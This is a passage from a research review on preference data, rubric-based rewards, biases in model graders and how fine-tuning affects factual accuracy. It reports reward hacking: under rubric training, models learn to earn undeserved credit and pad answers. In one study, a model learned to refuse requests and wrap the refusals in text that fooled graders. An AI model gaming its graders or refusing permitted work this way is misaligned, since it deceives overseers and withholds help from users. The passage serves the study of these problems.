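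Few of these preferences come from people who compared two answers side by side. The two collections with such comparisons are small, so at least 95% of the preferences must come from the third, SHP-2, which infers them from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. SHP-2 counts a later comment as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier one. Readers voted for what they liked, and many will not have checked the facts.

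The researchers took a sample of 5,074 pairs, about 30% of them from the collections with direct comparisons, and scored every answer on nine general criteria. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear model that predicts the preferred answer from the differences in scores. If *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are the two answers' scores on criterion *k*, and *p* is the probability that people prefer the first answer, the model has the form

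log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + … + *w*₉(*a*₉ − *b*₉)

The table gives the weights *w* that fitted the data best.

| Criterion | How the researchers scored it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence (how logically the answer is organised) | Language model with a scoring prompt | 0.59 |
| Completeness | Language model with a scoring prompt | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | Density of content words | 0.17 |
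| Use of examples | Language model, yes or no | 0.12 |
| Fluency | Language model with a scoring prompt | 0.09 |
| Factuality | VeriScore | 0.05 |
| Specificity | Trained classifier | 0.04 |
| Grammar | LanguageTool, a grammar checker | −0.04 |
| Relevance | Language model with a scoring prompt | −0.31 |

If two answers differ only in coherence, by one point, the more coherent one has a 64% chance of being preferred. Organisation is the best predictor in the list, well ahead of fluency and grammar, perhaps because nearly all the answers were readable enough.

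The other weights are harder to interpret. Relevance has a negative weight, although people surely do not dislike it. Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers score well on relevance but put readers off. The negative weight could also arise because relevance and coherence scores tend to rise together, which makes it hard for a regression to separate their effects. The low weight for factuality may partly reflect VeriScore's errors, since noise in a score usually pulls its weight towards zero.

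On test pairs, the linear model predicted the human preference 68.3% of the time, compared with 69.4% for GPT-4o, 68.4% for Llama 4 Scout and 68.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Giving GPT-4o the definitions of the nine criteria raised its accuracy only to 69.8%. With at most about 1,400 test pairs, the margin of error is more than two percentage points, so the four models are effectively tied. The three language models used as graders are older, and newer ones may do better.

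The researchers also tested the graders for biases (a later section covers these more generally):

- **Position.** Swapping the two answers lowered accuracy by 2.0 points for Gemini and 1.7 for Llama, and raised it by 0.5 for GPT-4o. These figures understate the number of changed verdicts, because some changes turn a wrong verdict into a right one.
- **Length.** When GPT-4o disagreed with the human preference, it chose the longer answer in 248 of 419 cases (59%). The figures were 57% for Gemini and 54% for Llama.
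- **Consistency.** A grader that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. GPT-4o broke this rule in 4.7% of tests, Llama in 12.2% and Gemini in 15.3%.
- **Small changes in wording.** Replacing words with synonyms cut GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.6%, and character changes such as misspellings cut it by 10.7%. Misspellings do make a text less fluent, so some of the second drop may be reasonable.

Jahan and colleagues describe the linear model as free of position and length bias. The scores it compares do not depend on the order of the answers, which supports the claim about position bias. The claim about length bias is less certain, because language models supply several of the scores and could favour longer answers.

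### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose a grader scores the oxygen answer and the jumbled answer about bread from 1 to 5 on five criteria.

| Criterion | Orderly, with the oxygen mistake | Jumbled but true | Equal weights | Accuracy-first weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Completeness | 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Organisation | 5 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Fluency | 5 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
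| Conciseness | 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With equal weights, the orderly answer wins 4.2 to 3.8. With accuracy-first weights, the jumbled one wins 4.4 to 3.6. If the other four criteria share the remaining weight equally, the ranking reverses when accuracy passes a third of the total. The weights from LFQA-HP-1M would favour the orderly answer by a wide margin, since they count coherence much more than factuality.

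Either ranking can be reasonable, depending on who will use the answer. A teacher preparing a handout could correct one wrong word far more quickly than rearrange the text, but a reader who knows no chemistry would be better off with the jumbled answer. Xu and colleagues concluded from experts' disagreements that a single overall score for a long answer is not meaningful, and recommended scoring its qualities separately.

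### Rubric scores as training rewards

However, training a model on several qualities at once requires a rule for weighing their scores against each other. The simplest use of a rubric is to select examples for SFT. Wu and colleagues used their small grader to select the better half of 24,000 writing examples. Models trained on that half scored 8.49 on WritingBench, while models trained on the full set scored 8.45 or 8.46. Filtering halved the training data but barely raised the score, and the same grader both filtered the examples and scored the models.

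Online reinforcement learning uses the rubric score directly. Gunjal and colleagues set out this approach in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). A model grader decides which criteria each new answer meets, and the usual reward is

*R* = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

with results below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearest limit. Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the grader sees the whole checklist and gives a single score.

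*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that explicit aggregation lets a model make up for failing important criteria by meeting easy ones. For example, a rubric for explaining why bread rises might give five points for naming carbon dioxide and one point each for mentioning sugar, gluten, bubbles, the oven and kneading. An answer that wrongly names oxygen but mentions all five minor topics earns 5/10, the same as an answer that names carbon dioxide and mentions none of them. If adding topics is easier for the model than correcting its facts, it will learn to add topics.

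To test the effects of such training, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. Some runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then graded the answers again.

With the stronger grader, the medical model's HealthBench score rose throughout training to 0.316. With the weak grader, it peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain, although the training reward kept rising. The model had learned to earn credit its answers did not deserve. Among the medical criteria that the weak grader newly marked as met at each stage, the share that all three leading models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical errors were giving credit for half of a two-part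 requirement, for a point the answer only implied, or for mentioning the right general topic.

Better grading did not solve a second problem, which is that answers can improve on the rubric while getting worse overall. On the medical questions, the three leading models preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model's answers for 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but lower for factual correctness (by 0.85), relevance (1.10), conciseness (2.91) and overall quality (1.02). Model graders are more often biased towards long answers than short ones, so a bias against length is unlikely to explain these results.

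Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what the rubrics list. About 90% of the weight in their training rubrics rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of "presence" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew longer and contained more false claims. Listing facts that an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could become bloated, misleading or hard to follow.

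This evidence is correlational, comes from one training run per set-up, and relies only on models as judges. The researchers did not score organisation separately, but the same mechanism could harm it. Each added fact earns credit wherever it appears, and a checklist that never mentions order does not reward the model for preserving it.

Several remedies appeared in 2026, and they address different parts of the problem:

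- **Grouping criteria.** *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If "names carbon dioxide" and "mentions bubbles" are in one group, the second can no longer make up for the first.
- **Varying the criteria.** Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, score a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so the model never has a fixed checklist to exploit. This needs no new criteria and no extra calls to the grader.
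- **Adding penalties.** Some developers add negative criteria for known faults, which takes more work and covers only the faults they have thought of.
- **Repairing the rubric.** *RubricArmor* (2026) corrects defects before training starts, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria and their weights during training in response to the model's errors.
- **Stopping early.** Mahmoud and colleagues compare how likely the model is to write a given answer with and without the rubric in its prompt. Training should narrow this gap, and when it stops narrowing, developers can stop too. In all four main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 training steps of the point where the leading models' rubric scores peaked.

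Grouping and random selection only change how the listed criteria count, so they cannot protect a quality that the rubric omits. Early stopping has the same limit. With the stronger grader, the gap kept narrowing until training ended, even though judges without the rubric preferred the base model. To protect organisation, developers would have to add it to the rubric or pair the rubric with a comparison of whole answers, like the one Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use alongside precision and detail level.

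## How far can model graders be trusted?

Comparing whole answers protects their organisation during training only if the grader can tell which answer is better, and graders often cannot when two long answers are close in quality. On the largest recent test of this ability, the best single models picked the better answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 80% for human annotators. Graders also have biases, such as favouring long answers and text from related models, and training can exploit these biases to raise scores without improving the answers.

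### LFQA-E: picking the better of two long answers

*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,618 questions and 7,323 pairs of answers in 15 subjects. The 1,026 English questions came from recent posts on Explain Like I'm Five, and the top-ranked reply served as the reference answer. The 592 Chinese questions came from mock university-entrance exams and postgraduate entrance exams, and teachers and professors wrote the references. These exams existed only as offline files, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Two experts checked each reference, and the researchers dropped it if either found it inadequate.

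LFQA-E deliberately uses pairs that are hard to judge. Human answers in a pair had similar exam marks or upvote counts, and the model answers came from two models of similar strength, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo. Two annotators compared each pair with the reference answer, noting which key points each answer covered, and could declare a tie. They agreed substantially (a kappa of 0.65). Nearly all the answers were fluent, so the annotators judged mainly factuality and completeness, and LFQA-E therefore tests whether graders recognise better content rather than better organisation.

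The table shows how often each method matched the annotators' verdict, in per cent. Every method that could use the reference answer had it.

| Method | English | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three new annotators with doctorates | 83.3 | 76.5 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 | 64.8 | 60.1 | 62.5 |
| G-Eval (combines GPT-4o outputs) | 68.0 | 55.2 | 61.6 |
| o1-mini | 62.9 | 58.9 | 60.9 |
| ChatEval (several GPT-4o calls confer) | 70.7 | 49.9 | 60.3 |
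| Auto-J (a small model trained to grade) | 66.8 | 51.9 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 53.2 | 57.5 |
| ROUGE | 55.5 | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| Choosing the longer answer | 42.8 | 52.6 | 47.7 |

Model graders almost never called a tie. When the annotators called one, the seven models tested agreed with them between 2% and 15% of the time. But ties explain only part of the gap, since leaving them out raised o1-mini's average to just 65.8%. On the Chinese questions, every method did worse when both answers came from models, and DeepSeek-V3 lost 14.2 points. The methods also disagreed with each other. Among six of them, the highest kappa between any two on the English questions was 0.43.

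The most common errors were missing the key points and failing to penalise irrelevant or false material. In one example, GPT-4o graded an answer to a question about how police track down a fugitive. It marked the answer down for mentioning credit-card records, on the grounds that the reference had called them ineffective, but the reference does not mention credit cards.

These graders date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, though not always. On the older expert comparisons by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 68.9% and GPT-4o 70.0%. Training a grader may help more than switching to a newer model. Reinforcement learning raised a small grader, Qwen2.5-7B, from 60.6% to 68.6% on the English part, but the training used the benchmark's own questions, so the gain may not carry over to other questions.

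### The order of the answers

LFQA-E measures graders' overall accuracy but not the causes of their errors. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested biases one at a time on three more recent graders, with 500 pairs for each. To test for order bias, they swapped the two answers and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. In the other tests below, one answer was right and the other wrong, and the wrong one had the feature that might mislead the grader. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that were consistent in the order test or correct in the others.

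| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict after a swap | 87.4 | 80.0 | 83.7 |
| Wrong answer is longer | 94.0 | 95.0 | 76.4 |
| Wrong answer has professional formatting | 97.6 | 95.2 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answer sounds confident, right one unsure | 99.0 | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| Wrong answer cites invented sources | 78.8 | 71.2 | 51.0 |

Yin and colleagues do not report accuracy on the same pairs without the misleading feature, so the graders might have made some of the errors even without it. Most of the questions were short factual or mathematical ones, and answers to these are easier to judge than long answers.

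Order matters because a grader processes the second answer with the first already in its input, so it never treats the two alike. Older graders were much worse in this respect. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, showed pairs in both orders to four families of open-weight models from 2024, and 55.4% of the verdicts changed. Random inconsistency cannot produce a rate that high. If a grader has a stable favourite and picks it with probability *p* each time, its two verdicts differ with probability

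2*p*(1 − *p*)

which is never more than 50%. If it instead ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability *q*, the two verdicts name different answers with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

Gemma 2 changed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs, which fits a *q* of about 0.88.

The usual correction for position bias is to have the grader compare each pair in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the verdicts differ. This cancels out any preference for one position but takes twice as many grader calls. It also discards any real preference the grader had on the tied pairs, and it doesn't correct biases towards features of the text itself, which are the same in either order.

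### Length

Longer answers tend to be more complete, but a grader that relies on length will also reward padding. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places, after controlling for which model wrote it. In simulated consultations with patients, the rise was as much as three places. Some of the longer answers may have been better, so these figures are an upper limit on the bias.

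Comparing graders with people helps to separate the two. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. Length had no reliable effect on the researchers who judged them, but Gemma 3 and Qwen3 strongly favoured longer answers. On a second set of only 169 pairs, people favoured longer answers even more than the graders did. A preference for length is therefore not always a mistake, and not all graders have it. Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically to grade, showed almost none, and the leading models that Mahmoud and colleagues used without a rubric preferred the base model's shorter answers.

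Asking a grader to disregard length achieves little. When Hou and colleagues added such an instruction, at least 97% of verdicts stayed the same. A statistical correction works better. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a grader compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Its length-controlled version, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, fits a regression to the grader's verdicts. In simplified form:

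log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = model effect + instruction effect + *b* × (length difference)

Here *p* is the probability that the grader prefers the model's answer. The benchmark then sets the length difference to zero and recalculates the win rate to estimate how the model would have done if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. The regression does not separate padding from useful detail, so a model whose answers are longer because they contain more useful detail loses credit for that detail. The adjustment does not remove the grader's other biases from the score.

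### The grader's own text, and its relatives'

If a grader ranks its own model's answer first, it may be biased or it may be right. Ansari and colleagues separated the two by keeping the answer fixed and changing the grader:

bias = (average rank from the other seven graders) − (rank from the model that wrote the answer)

All the graders rank the same text, so its quality cancels out when their rankings are compared. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Win rates would have given very different results. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but its bias was only 0.97 places because the other graders usually ranked that answer near the top too.

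The graders in this test did not know who had written each answer. Telling them reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, so hiding names does not protect against it. Removing the rubric left the bias almost unchanged, at 1.26. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so it is not yet clear whether a model or its outside graders judged its answers more accurately.

Graders also favour text from models in their own family. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, no model judged its own text, but each family received on average 6.7 percentage points more support from a grader in the same family than from the others. The size of the apparent bias again depends on how it is measured. Comparing a grader's support for its own family with its support for other families gave 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. Comparing different graders'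 support for the same family gave 7.6 points for both.

Familiarity is a likely cause of graders' preference for text from their own model family. Each word or word-piece in such text was about twice as predictable to them, and controlling for predictability in a regression reduced the family effect by 61%. That is a correlation, and the more predictable text could also be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) provides some experimental support, since rewriting different models' answers in a single style reduced self-preference. But rewriting is a poor correction when the test covers organisation, because it can remove differences that the grader should assess.

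### Style over substance

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known early evidence that graders put style before content. Four graders scored answers overall and for style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across the models tested, style scores correlated with overall scores at 0.999, correctness at 0.881 and conciseness at 0.114. This does not prove that style determined the overall scores, since a grader that rates an answer highly overall may also raise its scores on each criterion.

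The researchers therefore also altered the top-scoring model's answers and had them graded again. Changing one important fact in every answer, for example from "always" to "never", lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in a sarcastic tone, with the facts unchanged, lowered it by 96%. The grader in this second test was GPT-4o-mini, a small model even at the time.

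In tests by Yin and colleagues, professional formatting and a confident tone misled Claude Opus 4.6 on fewer than 3% of pairs. However, the formatting test used maths problems, which a grader can solve for itself. Feuer and colleagues put altered facts inside long answers, where a grader has to detect an error before it can judge how much it matters. No comparable test on long answers has settled whether the newest graders would do much better.

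### Invented citations and other signs of authority

Invented citations can still mislead model graders. When the wrong answer cited invented studies and the right one cited nothing, Gemma 4 did no better than chance, and even Opus 4.6 chose wrongly on 106 of 500 pairs. Labels describing the author can also sway graders. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached such labels to answers from Explain Like I'm Five and found that GPT-4o favoured supposed experts over other people, people over language models, and all of them over unknown authors.

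Yin and colleagues tried two corrections. Adding a warning about the bias to the grader's instructions raised Opus 4.6's accuracy on the citation test from 78.8% to 90.6% and Gemma 4's from 51.0% to 74.8%. The other correction was to have the grader review its first verdict for bias. This worked better for most biases, but on citations it corrected only 28 of Opus 4.6's 106 errors, while the warning corrected 62. Typically, the grader recognised during the review that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still judged its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

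A warning works only for biases the developer has thought of, and it can make the grader slightly less consistent. The warning about order lowered Opus 4.6's consistency from 87.4% to 85.6%. A warning also doesn't enable the grader to check whether a plausible citation is real.

### Why a grader needs evidence to check facts

A grader without retrieval can check a claim only against the text it is given and what it learned in training. If it never learned the fact, it has to judge by how plausible the claim sounds. This is a serious limitation, since even the leading model on AA-Omniscience failed to answer about a fifth of the questions correctly. A grader trained on data similar to the answering model's will also tend to know little about the obscure subjects that the answering model gets wrong most often. If one model both writes and grades, a false belief that led it to make a claim will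 also lead it to accept that claim.

Hou and colleagues' work on citations shows how access to the cited sources affects grading. Their human judges could open them, and marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list. The model graders had only the text and showed no such effect. When the researchers damaged the reference lists of some answers, the model graders reacted to what looked odd on the page. Giving papers the wrong years or scrambling the words of their titles lowered an answer's support by 6 to 20 percentage points. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title linked to the wrong paper, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, although this would make the citations useless to a reader.

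A grader that can search is able to check claims, but it still has to use the evidence properly. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two graders inspected the same database transfer and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also seen a false note from an "expert" reviewer, and it still marked the transfer as failed. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a similar finding that citation graders accept claims that the cited passage does not support. These results are a reason to split an answer into claims and check each one against evidence, as VeriScore does, instead of asking for a single verdict on the whole text.

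### When the same models train and test

Developers often use one family of models to write example answers, label preference pairs, score answers during reinforcement learning and measure the final result. Suppose a grader's score is the sum of an answer's real quality and a bonus for features that this grader happens to like. Training on its output can raise both parts. If the same grader then runs the test, the reported improvement is

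reported gain = gain in quality + gain in the grader's bonus

and nothing in the score separates the two. An unrelated grader has its own bonus, but training has not aimed at it.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a grader favours a model trained on the grader's own answers. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers used SFT to train one copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Gemini then each judged the two copies against each other. The leakage score is the percentage by which a grader's win rate for its own student, the copy trained on its answers, exceeds the two graders' average win rate for that student. If GPT-4o gave its student 60% of the wins and Gemini gave the same student 40%, the average would be 50% and the score 20%. The measured score, averaged over both students and two benchmarks, was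 23.6%. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, however, it was close to zero, so the effect depends on which models are involved.

Training with DPO instead of SFT lowered the score to 5.2%, probably because in SFT the student copied text that the related model had written, whereas in DPO that model only chose between answers from other sources. The leakage could be greater if GPT-4o and Gemini had also written the answers in the pairs, as often happens in practice. After SFT, the score was still 8.9% when the grader was a different model from the teacher's series, and 2.8% when it came from an older series by the same company. Correcting for length does not remove this bias, since the score after SFT was 18.4% on the length-controlled AlpacaEval, one of the two benchmarks.

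Li and colleagues tested several remedies on comparisons that people had already judged, measuring how much a grader's errors favoured its students. The measure was 17.8 with no remedy, 18.3 with instructions to the grader, 18.7 with paraphrased answers and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. Only adjusting the grader's scores using a separate held-out set of comparisons reduced it by a large amount, to 7.3. Some bias still remained, and this remedy needs suitable data for each new grader and task.

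Online reinforcement learning carries a greater risk, because training can keep pushing the model towards whatever raises its score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small graders to imitate gpt-oss-120b and used them to train other models. With graders that gave a score straight away, the training score rose almost to the maximum, while gpt-oss-120b's score for the same answers eventually fell. This divergence between the training grader and a separate grader is the usual sign of reward hacking.

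With graders that reasoned before scoring, gpt-oss-120b's score rose too. But when the researchers read one trained model's answers, they found that the model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse requests and surround the refusals with text that persuaded graders to approve. On the creative-writing part of another benchmark, Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred this model's output to the baseline's about 90% of the time. Changing the grader therefore doesn't guarantee a reliable test. However, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so a less closely related grader might have been harder to fool.

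### Panels, reference answers and human audits

A panel of graders from different companies reduces the effect of each grader's favouritism. In Ansari and colleagues' data, a model's judgement of itself is one of eight, so an average bias of 1.22 places shifts its mean rank by only about 0.15. A shift that small can still change a ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth on the full panel but would come fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5, if every model's judgement of itself were left out. The effect is larger with smaller panels. Awuni and colleagues found that when one grader on a panel came from the same model family as a candidate, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel.

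Using a mix of graders does not cancel biases they share, such as a preference for longer answers, and it does not guarantee accuracy. Awuni and colleagues' panel matched the consensus of two human annotators on only 57.1% of comparisons. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched it on 42.1%.

Reference answers give a grader facts that it may lack. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores shift with the choice of reference and recommends using one that would earn full marks. Even with expert-checked references, the graders in LFQA-E still chose wrongly about 40% of the time. A good answer may also go beyond the reference or use a different order.

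Human audits are the main safeguard against biases that all the graders share, but people also disagree. In Awuni and colleagues' study, the two annotators gave the same verdict on 266 of 400 pairs, even after the researchers had excluded a third annotator for unreliable work. Audits are also slow, because estimating a grader's agreement with people to within five percentage points takes up to about 385 comparisons. LFQA-E's annotators needed seven minutes per comparison. At that rate, 385 comparisons would take one person about 45 hours, and the total would double if two people judged every pair.

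An audit for gross failures can be much smaller. If a fault affects 5% of a model's answers, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one case. Liu and colleagues read about 100 outputs from the model that had fooled two graders and found the same trick throughout.

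## What does supervised fine-tuning do to accuracy?

SFT needs no grader during training, so it avoids the reward hacking described above. But the example answers can make a model less accurate even if every statement in them is true. The safest examples contain only facts that the model can already produce, and models trained on such examples tend to say less and refuse more often.

### What the loss rewards

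SFT adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. For a question *q* and an example answer with tokens *t*₁ to *t*_T_, the loss is

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ log *P*(*t*ᵢ | *q*, *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁)

where *P* is the probability the model gives to each token of the example after reading the question and the example's earlier tokens. Suppose the question is which gas yeast produces, the example answer is "Yeast gives off carbon dioxide", and each word is one token.

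| Token | Yeast | gives | off | carbon | dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| −log (probability) | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.01 |

The loss is the average of the bottom row, about 0.45. Raising the probability of "carbon" from 0.40 to 0.72 would reduce the loss by the same amount as raising the probability of "gives" from 0.50 to 0.90. The first change makes a factual error less likely, while the second only favours "gives off" over wordings such as "releases".

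The loss also doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability. At the fourth word, the loss would be the same whether the other 0.60 were on "oxygen", which is false, or on "CO₂", which is true. Training lowers the probability of both, because probabilities must add up to 1, but it does not lower "oxygen" any further for being false. The model is also always given the example's earlier tokens instead of its own, so it gets no feedback on the false sentences it would have written itself.

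Models learn style before new facts because format, tone and length are similar across most training examples, whereas a particular fact may appear only once. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* that models picked up a question-and-answer format within one or two passes through the training data and learned new facts only later.

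### Training on facts the model does not know

Several researchers had suggested by 2023 that SFT encourages false claims by training models on facts they don't know. Suppose an example biography names the birthplace of an obscure painter, and the model has never learned it. The model can reduce its loss by memorising the answer or by giving more probability to plausible towns. After many such examples, it may have learned to name a town whether or not it has the information.

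In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with short factual questions on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They asked the model each question 170 times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then trained copies of the model on sets of examples that were the same size but had different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

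The more unknown facts a copy had learned, the lower its accuracy. A linear formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* and *u* are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, as fractions of the training set. The formula implies a score of about 44% after learning only known facts and 29% after learning only unknown ones. When the researchers trained only on unknown facts, accuracy fell even on facts the model had previously got right every time, from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

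The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping after five to ten passes over the training data avoided most of the harm. With training stopped at that point, leaving out the unknown examples made almost no difference. Training on facts the model got right only some of the time gave the best accuracy, 43.6%, against 40.5% for facts it always got right.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, predicted that a model given a question it cannot answer would make a "blind guess", meaning the single set of answer probabilities that minimises total loss across all the unfamiliar training examples. To test this, they trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions and changed only the unfamiliar examples. When the answer was B for half of these examples and C for the other half, the model's answers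 to unfamiliar test questions moved towards an even split between B and C. When the unfamiliar examples had varied answers, its guesses spread across all four letters.

Kang and colleagues also trained the model on Wikipedia-based biographies and plot summaries. Only 47% of the facts in its biographies and 45% in its plot summaries were true. It gave about as much detail on unfamiliar subjects as on familiar ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show, it described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. Online reinforcement learning with a reward model designed to avoid overrating unfamiliar claims raised accuracy to 64% for biographies and 80% for plot summaries, so SFT had left room for improvement. This is not evidence that unfamiliar facts caused the errors, because no version of the long-answer test removed those facts from the training examples.

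Two later studies did remove them. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on long human-written answers full of specialist detail. Using the whole collection instead of a tenth of it lowered precision on biographies from 56.5% to 50.2%. On WildHalu, a set of questions about people, places and things from real chatbot conversations, precision fell from 82.2% to 73.8%. After the researchers removed the quarter of claims the model was least certain about, adding data raised precision. They trained for only three passes, so early stopping may protect long answers less well than Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest.

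Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Stick to What You Know*. They trained Qwen3-4B on the same prompts with the same number of refusals, and varied the share of factual claims in the other answers that were already part of the model's knowledge. Precision on biographies was 39.1% when none of the claims were known, 39.5% when half were and 51.8% when all were. On WildHalu, the corresponding figures were 79.0%, 78.7% and 84.7%. Training on half-known answers was no better than training on unknown ones, which does not match the linear trend in the short-answer experiment.

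Some of the improvement also came from skipping harder subjects. The model trained on known claims declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies, compared with 4 for the model trained on unknown claims. Precision excludes refusals, so declining to write about the most obscure people raises it even if the remaining biographies are no more accurate.

### Guessing or forgetting?

Kaplan and colleagues confirmed the short-answer result on newer models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, but disputed the explanation. In their main experiment, accuracy on facts the model had known before training peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as it learned new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained no new facts. They attribute the fall to interference, in which learning about one subject disturbs what the model has stored about similar subjects.

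To separate interference from learned guessing, one experiment taught models invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Training on a million facts about places with realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on a million facts about places with random codes reduced it by at most 4. Partly scrambled names had intermediate effects. If training on unknown facts only taught the model to guess, both realistic names and random codes should have reduced accuracy by similar amounts.

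This is good evidence for interference, but it does not rule out guessing, because a model could learn to guess only about subjects that resemble those in its training data. The two explanations also cover different errors, since interference explains why a model loses facts it had, while blind guessing explains what it writes about subjects it never knew.

If interference is the problem, developers may not need to remove new facts. Kaplan and colleagues added a second term to the loss:

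total loss = SFT loss + *λ* × (difference from an earlier copy's token probabilities)

The earlier copy is a snapshot of the model after one pass of training on known facts, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. This method, called self-distillation, reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without it. When the model was trained on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, its accuracy fell 1.7 points from its peak with self-distillation, compared with 7.4 without it, and a model grader was no less likely to prefer its answers. The factual tests used short answers, so the effect on long ones is unknown.

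### Changing the example answers

Most other remedies keep the standard loss and change the training examples. Becker and colleagues compared several on Qwen3-4B, using 3,468 prompts from a public collection of conversations. The table shows precision, the total number of supported claims and the number of refusals on 500 WildHalu subjects and 500 biographies.

| Example answers | WildHalu: precision (%) | Supported claims | Refusals | Biographies: precision (%) | Supported claims | Refusals |
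|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 76.6 | 8,059 | 2 | 36.0 | 5,061 | 4 |
| Model's own, unchecked | 73.0 | 7,882 | 6 | 34.0 | 5,066 | 6 |
| Model's own, checked against Wikipedia | 80.1 | 7,842 | 1 | 42.3 | 3,663 | 6 |
| Human-written, minus low-confidence claims | 81.2 | 8,111 | 0 | 45.1 | 5,043 | 3 |
| Human-written, minus claims the model cannot recall | 84.2 | 6,157 | 55 | 56.2 | 2,561 | 252 |

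The supervised stage of FLAME, a method covered in the next section, is based on the idea that a model's own answers should contain mostly facts it knows. But these answers also contain its mistakes, and training on them unchecked did not help here. Checking them against Wikipedia and rewriting them with only the supported claims raised precision on both sets, but reduced the number of supported claims in biographies by 28%. The model expanded its draft before the check, and without this step the number fell further, to 2,453.

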